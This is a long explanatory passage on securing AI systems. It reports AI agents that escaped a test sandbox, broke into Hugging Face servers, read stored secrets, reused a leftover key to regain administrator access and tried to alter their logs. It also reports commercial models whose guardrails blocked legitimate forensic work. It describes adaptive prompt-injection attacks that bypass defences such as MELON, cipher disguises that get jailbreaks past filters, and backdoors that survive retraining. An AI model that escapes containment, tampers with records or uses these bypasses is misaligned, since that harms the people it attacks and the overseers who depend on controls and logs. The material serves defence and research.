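| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |

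The other eight defences did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against most of them, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters.

MELON, another of the twelve, shows how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. It runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's task with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call was probably prompted by the text the tools returned, so MELON raises an alarm. The search program succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about this method. When given that information, it made the planted instruction conditional, so that the agent would obey it during the real task but not during a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

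Human contestants did even better than the search program. On a selected set of scenarios, the program succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had large computing budgets and could see the confidence score of any filter they attacked, advantages that a real attacker may lack. Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break each defence, and did not measure how many resources it would take. A bank using one of these filters would see fewer than 90% of attacks succeed, because many real attackers are careless or give up. The team still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

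### Repeating the test in 2026

Later results are mostly similar. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents built on a small open model, and concluded that a defence chosen for its score on fixed attacks can fail once an attacker adapts to it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. The secrets were fixed, which presumably made them easy for code to recognise, but no check that simple could catch harmful advice.

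The largest advance since 2025 is a stronger automated attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in a well-known public contest. The Google DeepMind team then had 16 AI agents attack models in each of 100 new scenarios. The agents shared notes and could make 320 attempts between them. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

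| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

The attacker's goal in each scenario was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model ignores outside instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might be more careful about a harmful action such as sending money. They also switched off the separate protections that Google puts around Gemini. In a smaller test with those protections on, their attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios when allowed up to 25 attempts.

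Some developers have become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence tested only on fixed attacks, apart from an adaptive attack program that, for most models, never came close enough to success to learn anything. Its developers did not count this in their favour, because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Designs that restrict an agent's actions, such as CaMeL, have had less adaptive testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them with attackers who know the policy, forge labels on data and try to talk people into approving actions. In June, it was still unclear whether these designs would hold up better than filters.

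### Many attempts and several filters

Suppose a single attempt to trick the bank's assistant into a refund has a 1% chance of success, and fraudsters make 100 independent attempts a day. The chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the bank reduces the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the daily chance falls to about 10%, but fraudsters can bring it back to about 63% by making ten times as many attempts.

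Real attack attempts are rarely independent. In Anthropic's screen-operating test of Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached nearly 100%, so some cases must be much harder than others. Kurakin and colleagues' attackers did not slow down in this way. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Gemini 3.8 Flash's 34% resistance after 150 attempts would fall to 10% after 320, which is what they measured. For Gemini 4 Argon, the same calculation gives 74%, but they measured 66%. The attacking agents learned from their failures, which probably made up for the harder cases that remained.

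Adding filters helps less than it seems. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if the second also misses half of what the first misses, the combined rate is 5%, and if both miss the same attacks, it is still 10%. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that both filters miss, keeping the versions that pass one and rewording them until they pass the other. This is easier when the filters were trained on similar examples. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones.

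*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) therefore recommends detectors that work in unrelated ways, so that an attacker has to pass several different tests at once. This is sensible, but even fully independent detectors would only cut the miss rate to 1%, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would again have a 63% chance of success. Each filter also adds false alarms, so two that each block 2% of honest requests can together block nearly 4%. The bank would gain more from a layer that does not read text, such as a cap on refunds, because rewording an attack does not raise the cap.

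### Does Gödel's theorem rule out secure guardrails?

Testing can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is sound. Vassilev's proof about finite sets of guardrails, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, is meant to settle the matter in principle.

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a number n, and for a forbidden prompt x consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, since there are only finitely many shorter programs and each outputs at most one prompt.
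3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some x. Someone could then write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which it finds a proof.
4. This program is short. It consists of a fixed piece of code and the number n, which takes only about 20 bits to write even when n is a million. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
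5. A program shorter than n bits therefore outputs x, which contradicts the statement the checker proved. So the checker can never prove the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Steps 2 to 5 follow a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. They do not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without that information. For example, a prompt might request a scam message and then list a million random digits. A checker may be unable to prove that no short program outputs this prompt, but a filter that blocks every request for a scam message will still block it.

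Another problem is that the program in step 3 has to go through the forbidden prompts, so it must be able to tell which prompts are forbidden. If it can, the same code would serve as a perfect filter, so the argument depends on what it is supposed to rule out.

Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of its two cases, programs of at most n bits can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker proves the statement, but a reliable checker never proves a false statement, so this case shows nothing about attacks.

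The simplest counterexample is a filter that blocks every prompt. It has a single rule and lets no attack through. Such a filter is useless, and Vassilev's definition of alignment does require a system to process acceptable prompts, but his proof never uses that requirement. A theorem about guardrails has to use it, because the difficulty is blocking attacks while still serving legitimate users.

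### What a perfect filter would have to do

No one seems to have published an objection that names Vassilev's proof, but two papers from November 2026 address the same question and include the missing requirement.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model able to produce any text, an exact guard exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. An exact guard would provide such an algorithm, because someone could take any text, search for a prompt that makes the model produce it, and check whether the guard blocks that output.

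An algorithm can check for phrases on a banned list, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever take a harmful action. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote the paper.

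Under a policy of this kind, a guard can stop every forbidden output only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem does not quantify the resulting loss of usefulness, and the errors may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle seldom arises except in programs designed to cause it. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice, a guard that blocks all forbidden outputs and no permitted ones exists in principle, although there may be no practical way to build it.

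Amer and colleagues also note that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on named actions, without predicting anything, if it sees every action a running program takes and can stop each one. For example, the bank can refuse a payment to a stranger when a program tries to make it, even though it cannot always tell from the program's text whether the program will ever try.

### Filters weaker than the model

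A perfect filter might be possible in principle but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, locked messages that anyone can create quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing, done one step after another.

The attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The attacker then takes a program that writes ordinary prompts, using random numbers to choose the words, and gives it the puzzle in place of those numbers. Because the puzzle looks random, the resulting prompt looks ordinary. The model recovers the puzzle from the words, spends the time needed to solve it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot tell this prompt from an ordinary one. The theorem requires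 the filter to accept ordinary prompts, so a filter that blocks everything is not a counterexample.

The result depends on the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally accept. It also depends on a model that unlocks puzzles and obeys what it finds, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They prove that no fast outside filter works for every possible model, but an ordinary chatbot may not behave like theirs. The 2025 paper also contains stronger versions of the result that apply even to slow filters, as long as the filters cannot break the encryption, but these versions require the model to help the attacker by using a secret or public key. A dishonest developer could build such a model, much as in Goldwasser and colleagues' work on undetectable backdoors.

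The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds a small experiment. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, 34% got past the small filter Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past another, ShieldGemma. After the researchers disguised the prompts with a simple cipher that shifts each letter, the figures rose to 88% and 92% respectively. The cipher is far weaker than a time-lock puzzle, but these filters apparently did not decode it, while capable models can. A filter could block any text it cannot decode, but this would also block some honest users who send code or write in unusual languages.

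Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot guarantee safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals. This supports designs such as Anthropic's linear probe, which the theorem does not cover because it has that access, but it does not prove that such probes are secure. The broader claim in the title of their 2025 paper, that intelligence and judgment are inseparable, goes well beyond their result, which concerns specially constructed models.

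### How long a test result lasts

Vassilev's practical advice is better supported than his proof. He told NIST that organisations should keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

Kurakin and colleagues' results are a good reason to keep testing. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three older Gemini models within 150 attempts, but failed in 13% of scenarios against an attacker as capable as itself. A developer who had tested it only against the older models would have had a perfect score that didn't reflect the stronger attackers already available. A useful test report therefore gives the date, the attacker's knowledge and tools, and the number of attempts.

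Developers also need new attacks when they update a defence. MetaSecAlign was trained on attacks, but it still failed in 96% of cases against new ones. Nasr and colleagues recommend the approach that worked for image models, in which the developer searches for new attacks throughout training. An update can also stop an attack before the attacker recovers the money spent developing it. Suppose a thief spends $10,000 finding a way to trick the bank's assistant, which can refund at most $1,000 a day without a clerk. If the bank notices and fixes the flaw within a week, the thief collects at most $7,000 and loses at least $3,000. If the bank takes a month, the thief can make a profit of about $20,000.

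## How is an attack on an AI system noticed and contained?

Every known filter lets some attacks through, so an organisation also has to notice successful attacks and stop them from doing more harm. Monitoring tools can detect traces of most attacks, but harmless behaviour leaves similar traces far more often. Staff must also be willing to act on an alarm before they are sure of its cause. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, staff at OpenAI investigated an accurate alarm and let the activity continue.

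### What monitors can and cannot see

The bank can monitor what goes into its AI systems, what comes out and what happens in between, though no single signal will catch every attack. *Defending AI Systems*, guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends looking for suspicious patterns in prompts, unexpected drift in a model's behaviour and unusual searches of its document store.

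| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Known jailbreaks and planted instructions | Attacks worded like ordinary business, as in EchoLeak |
| Outputs | Customers' records, scam messages, links to unknown sites | A believable false answer, such as a wrong phone number |
| Tool calls | A refund to an unfamiliar account | A refund that follows the rules but rests on a customer's lie |
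| Query patterns | One account trying many variations, or copying a model | A single attempt, or attempts spread over many accounts |
| Accuracy | Widespread poisoning, new tactics among fraudsters | A backdoor whose trigger has not appeared yet; a few altered payments |
| Files and weights | Changes since the last approved version | Poisoning before approval; manipulated inputs; theft by copying |

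Tool calls are the best place to look for an attack on the bank's assistant, because ordinary software can check a refund against the bank's records no matter how the attacker worded the instruction.

Accuracy is a slow signal of an attack, because the bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when a customer complains. It is also too coarse to reveal a small attack. The 400 successful altered payments a year in the bank's threat model come to about one a day among a million payments, far too few to noticeably change average accuracy.

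### When most alarms are false

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.1% of normal requests raises 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are real. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the bank needs about 23 clerks working eight-hour days.

Even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If the bank instead reduced false alarms to 0.01% of normal requests, nearly half of all alarms would be real.

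The bank can also look for repeated alarms from the same account. Suppose that each day 200,000 customers make about five requests each, while the attacks come from five accounts that make 20 attempts each. If false alarms occur at random, only about two honest customers a day will set off more than one. A clerk who opens a case at an account's second alarm will have about seven cases a day, five of them real. In practice, more cases would be false, because a customer who writes in an unusual way may set off the detector repeatedly. The rule also misses an attacker who uses a new account for each attempt.

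The training organisation SANS recommends decoys, such as fake passwords and fake servers. No legitimate user or program has a reason to use a fake password, so nearly every alarm from one is real. The bank could leave a fake password in the assistant's document store, but an attacker who never tries it won't set off an alarm.

### What the logs have to contain

Ordinary security logs record who logged in, which program ran and which servers it contacted. If a planted instruction caused an AI system to issue a refund, these logs would show a genuine customer and an authorised program making a valid payment. Investigators need to know what text the model was given to find the cause.

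The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, says organisations should keep at least the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls, its document searches and the identity of the user behind each interaction. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds the versions of the model and its standing instructions, which show what rules applied at the time. The bank should also save the retrieved text, because an attacker can change a web page after the assistant has read it.

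These records put privacy at risk, because customers may tell the assistant about debts or illness, and anyone who steals the logs can read all of it. For prompts that are too sensitive to store in full, the Isle of Man centre suggests keeping a redacted copy, or a cryptographic hash with the time, user and model.

Hashing and redaction both make an investigation harder. A hash can confirm that a customer sent a particular known text, but nobody can read the text from it, and changing one letter produces a different hash. Redaction may remove account numbers, which investigators of a false refund need most. The bank could replace each account number with a code that stays the same throughout the logs, and keep the key to the codes elsewhere. Investigators could then see that 40 refunds went to one account before anyone looked up its owner. The codes would not hide what customers write about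 themselves, so the bank would still have to limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls this the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

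The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test they were taking of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. No person had told them to attack it. OpenAI had switched off their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had blocked direct access to the internet. But the agents could still reach Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages, and they used flaws in it to reach the internet.

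Most of the times in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report. The time of the agents' last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the victim's reconstruction. All times are in UTC.

| Date | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Early warning | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raises an alarm about activity on the network, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
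| 5–7 July | First containment | OpenAI discovers the Artifactory intrusion, takes the server offline, revokes credentials, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8–9 July | Escape | Agents reach the internet through other flaws in Artifactory |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Entry | A dataset that the agents uploaded makes a Hugging Face server reveal credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Entry | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
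| 13 July, 14:14 | Containment | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face has cut network access |
| 16 July | Disclosure | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Second detection | A tool at OpenAI raises an alarm about new activity inside its own network. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Link found | OpenAI and Hugging Face match the stolen credentials |
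| 21 July | Disclosure | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The alarm of 27 June was accurate, and responders traced it to the right test. They mistakenly let the test continue, perhaps because agents that attack software during a hacking test can appear to be doing what the test requires. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. After the July failure, it closed the routes to the internet that it had found, but the agents got online again within about a day of the restart.

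Hugging Face also had early signs. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alarms, but nobody rated them as serious enough or connected them during the attack. SANS adds that each of the agents' probes was too minor to cross the threshold for further attention. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's alarms eventually connected them. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July.

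By then the agents had already had most of a weekend to act. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so a response on the next working day was too late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI (2026) first told the public that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But according to its technical report, the alarm of 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's own network and came six days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. Staff took more than five hours after the alarm to begin stopping the tests, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

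OpenAI has since set time limits for its new monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The system should notify staff of worrying activity within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under those limits, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03 on 19 July, well before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. But such a rule is practical only for alarms that are rarely false. If the bank applied it to the detector with 1,000 false alarms a day, the assistant would almost never run.

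### Responding to a fraudulent refund

The current NIST guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides incident response into six functions. Three cover preparation (govern, identify and protect) and three cover the incident itself (detect, respond and recover). This edition leaves out detailed instructions because they change too quickly and vary too much between organisations. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) provides some of the missing detail for AI systems, with measures such as disabling tools, returning to an earlier model and putting a person in charge of approvals.

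Suppose a customer reports that the bank's assistant has sent $300 of her money to a stranger. The team first confirms what happened by finding the conversation, reading the shop's letter she uploaded and looking for other refunds to the same account. Submitting the letter again is a poor test because, as Microsoft points out, the same prompt may produce different outputs. If the letter's hidden instruction works one time in 20, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. If money is still leaving the bank, the team should block refunds before it finishes checking.

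Next, the team preserves the evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, advises securing the logs, recording the model version and documenting the full sequence of prompts and outputs before settling on an explanation. The bank should keep these records where the assistant cannot change them. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter the record of how they got an answer, although the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors used.

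Investigators may need AI to read the evidence of an attack. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents took, because the agents had encoded the rest. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine and first gave them to commercial models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, whose safety guardrails blocked much of the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the logs did not have to leave the company. The bank should choose and test an open-weight model that it can run itself before an attack happens.

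The team then cuts off the assistant's tools and credentials. It should disable refunds in the payment system instead of telling the model to stop, since a model that followed one planted instruction may follow another. It also has to replace any keys that an attacker could use to create new credentials. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found a signing key left over from the earlier intrusion and used it to make themselves administrators again.

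Someone must have the authority to take a model offline at once. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan makes an incident commander accountable for that decision, while engineers carry it out and lawyers advise. The bank needs such a person on every shift, including weekends.

Once the danger is contained, the bank switches to its fallback service. It tells the customer what happened, asks the receiving bank to freeze the money and warns other customers whose conversations contain the same hidden instruction. It also tells the model's supplier and, within the legal deadlines, any regulator it must notify. Hugging Face reported its breach to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens before it had finished assessing the damage. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in January 2025, describes how companies can voluntarily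 share details of an incident with the agency and with one another.

### Switching the assistant off or removing its tools

The bank has three main fallback modes. The figures below are invented, and are based on 200,000 customers using the assistant each day and each extra phone call taking six minutes.

| Fallback | What the assistant still does | Extra calls a day | Extra clerks | Remaining danger |
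|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | Nothing | 20,000 | 250 | Long waits for help |
| Remove all tools | Answers general questions | 8,000 | 100 | False answers |
| Remove refunds only | Answers questions and looks up accounts | 2,000 | 25 | False answers and leaked account details |

If the logs show that a hidden instruction in a letter caused the refund, removing the assistant's refund tool is probably enough. Under the bank's threat model, a read-only assistant would lose the bank about $110 a day, far less than the wages of 225 more clerks. If the team does not yet know how the attack worked, it should remove all the tools so that an attacker cannot use the assistant to look up records in the meantime.

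When the bank removes the tools, it should also switch off images and outside links, because an attack like EchoLeak can leak data through them. It should also clear any saved memory that might contain the planted instruction, after making a copy for the investigators.

The bank should switch the assistant off completely if someone has changed its standing instructions or its weights, or has control of the servers, because then none of its answers can be trusted. The bank may also have to switch it off if it cannot tell from its logs how far the attack reached. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that such uncertainty can lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". Better logs therefore make it easier to leave part of the service running.

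The fraud classifier needs a different fallback, because customers keep making payments while it is off. The bank could use a few fixed rules that hold large payments to new recipients and let small ones through. Until engineers had a classifier they could trust again, some fraud would get past these rules and some honest customers would have to wait.

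## Can a compromised system be restored, and how is its resilience measured?

While fixed rules temporarily replace the bank's fraud classifier, engineers have to produce a version they can trust. They can do this with confidence if the bank kept a copy from before the attack, or if they can find all the poisoned data and retrain without it. Repairing the poisoned model itself is much less certain, because many methods suppress a backdoor without removing it. Some losses, such as stolen weights, cannot be undone. A fair measure of resilience also has to include the harm done before anyone noticed the attack, which is often most of the total.

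### Going back to a clean version

The most certain repair is rollback, which means returning to an earlier saved version of a model, its data or its settings. Suppose a fraudster's payments first entered the classifier's training data on day 12, and the bank discovered this on day 30. Each day's version builds on the one before, so the last clean version is from day 11. The bank has to drop the 19 updates from day 12 to day 30 or recheck the data behind them, which is 19 million payments at a million a day. In the meantime, the day-11 classifier has not been trained on any kind of fraud that has appeared since.

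If the engineers don't know that the poison arrived on day 12, they can run the fraudster's known payments through the saved versions to find when the classifier began to approve them. If they halve the range each time, they need about five tests for 30 versions. But the classifier may have begun to approve them some days after the first poisoned payment arrived. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor formed only when there was enough poison, so a model can pass such a test with part of an attack already in its training data. It is safer to find the fraudster's accounts and go back to the version from before their first payment.

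A bank that keeps only the last 14 daily versions would have nothing older than day 17, and every copy would contain the poison. The bank must also store its saved versions where an intruder cannot alter them, and exclude the fraudster's accounts from future training data, or the next retraining will bring the poison back.

To roll back the assistant, the bank needs dated copies of its model and of its standing instructions, document store and saved memory, which can each hold planted text. Rollback doesn't help if the model already had a backdoor when the bank bought it, because the bank never had a clean version.

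### Training again without the poison

If there is no clean version, the bank can train a new classifier from scratch on cleaned data. The new classifier will be free of the poison only if the cleaning found all of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the cleaning misses some. They put a small patch of white pixels in the corner of some training images and gave them all the same label, so the classifier learned to assign that label to anything with the patch. They then removed some of the altered images and retrained from scratch.

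Removing 80% of the altered images was not enough, even though they had made up only 1% of the training data. In a training set of 50,000 images, removing 80% leaves 100 altered ones.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most for the examples the developer wants to remove, did better than retraining. It removed this backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the altered images, but it also noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on other images. It failed completely in another test, where the attacker had swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs.

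Finding the rest of the poison is difficult. Influence functions are statistical tools for tracing a wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it, but *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* (Li, Li and colleagues) found that even the most advanced ones could not do this reliably. The bank has an advantage over a developer who collects anonymous web pages, because every payment belongs to an account. Once the bank identifies one poisoned payment, it can exclude everything from that account and from others that share its phone number or device.

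Removing data can also trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds two sets of examples to the training data, one harmful and the other chosen to cancel its effect. The model behaves normally until the developer deletes the second set at the attacker's request, perhaps under a privacy law. The bank should therefore test a classifier retrained after a deletion request as carefully as any other new version.

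### Retraining only the affected parts

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) reduce the cost in *Machine Unlearning* with a method called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training). As in the voting defence against poisoning, the developer trains a separate sub-model on each part, or shard, of the data. If a shard contains bad data, the developer retrains only that shard's sub-model. A bank that already uses the voting defence therefore gets much of the same benefit.

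With 20 shards, one bad example affects one sub-model, and the bank has to redo a twentieth of the training. The saving shrinks quickly as the number of bad examples grows. If K bad examples are scattered at random over S shards, the expected number of shards affected is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

Each shard has a 95% chance of not containing a given bad example, and a 0.95^50, or 7.7%, chance of containing none of 50. On average, 50 bad examples affect about 18.5 of the 20 shards, so the bank has to redo nearly all the training. Bourtoule and colleagues found no speed-up once the number of examples to remove exceeded about three times the number of shards.

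If the bank assigns shards by customer, as it might for the voting defence, 50 bad payments from one account affect only one shard instead of being scattered at random across many. For privacy requests, Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest grouping the people who are most likely to ask for deletion. The bank could group newly opened accounts in a few shards, since a fraudster is more likely to use a new account than a ten-year-old one.

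The "sliced" part of the method further reduces retraining within each shard. The developer adds the shard's data in stages and saves the sub-model before each one, so retraining can roll back to the last save before the bad data. This skips only the earlier stages, which are the shortest because each stage trains on all the data added so far. If the bank added one day's payments at each of 30 stages, restarting at day 12 would still take about 86% of the shard's full training time.

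SISA also makes some models less accurate, because each sub-model sees less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed eight examples from a simple shopping dataset 4.6 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images for which the correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public data made the drop in accuracy considerably smaller. The bank's classifier has a task closer to the shopping one, so SISA is a reasonable choice for it, but would be a poor choice for a large language model.

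### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch. SISA removes that influence exactly. Most other methods are approximate, and adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model that they had trained to judge film reviews. The conditions were favourable, since each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining.

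The results depended heavily on the attacker's aim. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images lowered a classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train it on the clean data raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method usually failed when the attacker wanted particular inputs misclassified. Reversing the original training on the poisoned examples worked fairly well against such targeted attacks on the image classifier. It did not work on GPT-2, and it left the classifier in the accuracy test no more accurate than chance. *MUBox* (2025) also found that results vary widely with the type and setting of the attack.

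Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations and support both with experiments on simple models. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary ones do, so a small computing budget may not be enough to move them back. Poisoned examples also move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data improves the model in other ways but leaves the attacker's change in place.

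The study also found that a standard check on repairs can miss traces of the removed data. Most of the methods appeared to succeed on a common privacy test, which estimates whether a given example was in the training data. The researchers then used a more sensitive test. Before training, they had added random noise to some examples and recorded it, and after unlearning they could still detect a statistical trace of that noise in the models. A bank that repairs a classifier should therefore test for the effect of the poison itself, by running the fraudster's payments through the classifier again.

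### Removing backdoors from language models

Almost no one who uses a large language model can retrain it from scratch, so most research on repairing these models relies on fine-tuning. In the best-known early study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that some backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers better, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

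Newer experiments show that ordinary training can greatly weaken a backdoor without eliminating it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models that, when triggered, made them send a file of passwords to an attacker. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning them on examples of good work and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for solving tasks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked in 100 tests.

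| Model size | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Even a 7% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. These figures are for an ordinary backdoor, and Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker can make one that lasts longer.

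A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot train the model to ignore it. Several teams have therefore tried planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and training the model to ignore that one, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. This could work if both backdoors depend on the same internal mechanisms. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found evidence that they often do. Backdoors with the same purpose changed a model's internal signals in similar ways, even when one trigger was a word and the other a style of writing. Their method substantially reduced the success of unknown backdoors, but it assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do.

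Huang and colleagues tested the approach without that assumption, in 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion weights. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of cases. In others, the original survived, or its trigger now set off the defender's planted behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. In a detailed set of 40 runs, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35. In one case, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers even though the model's behaviour had returned to normal.

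Removing one backdoor does not always remove others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of backdoor in six models and removed them one at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing a backdoor that made it write in German also suppressed one that made it write in French, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of others. A short run of training on clean text alone removed none of the backdoors in the same model, so the transfer was not just forgetting. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studied the models that choose documents for an AI search agent. The backdoor planted by the defender disappeared completely, but the original persisted.

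These researchers could all measure their success because they had planted the original backdoor and knew its trigger. A company that buys a suspect model can confirm only that the backdoor it planted itself is gone. The method is worth trying on a model the company can't replace, but using it doesn't justify giving that model access to customers' money.

### Suppressed or erased?

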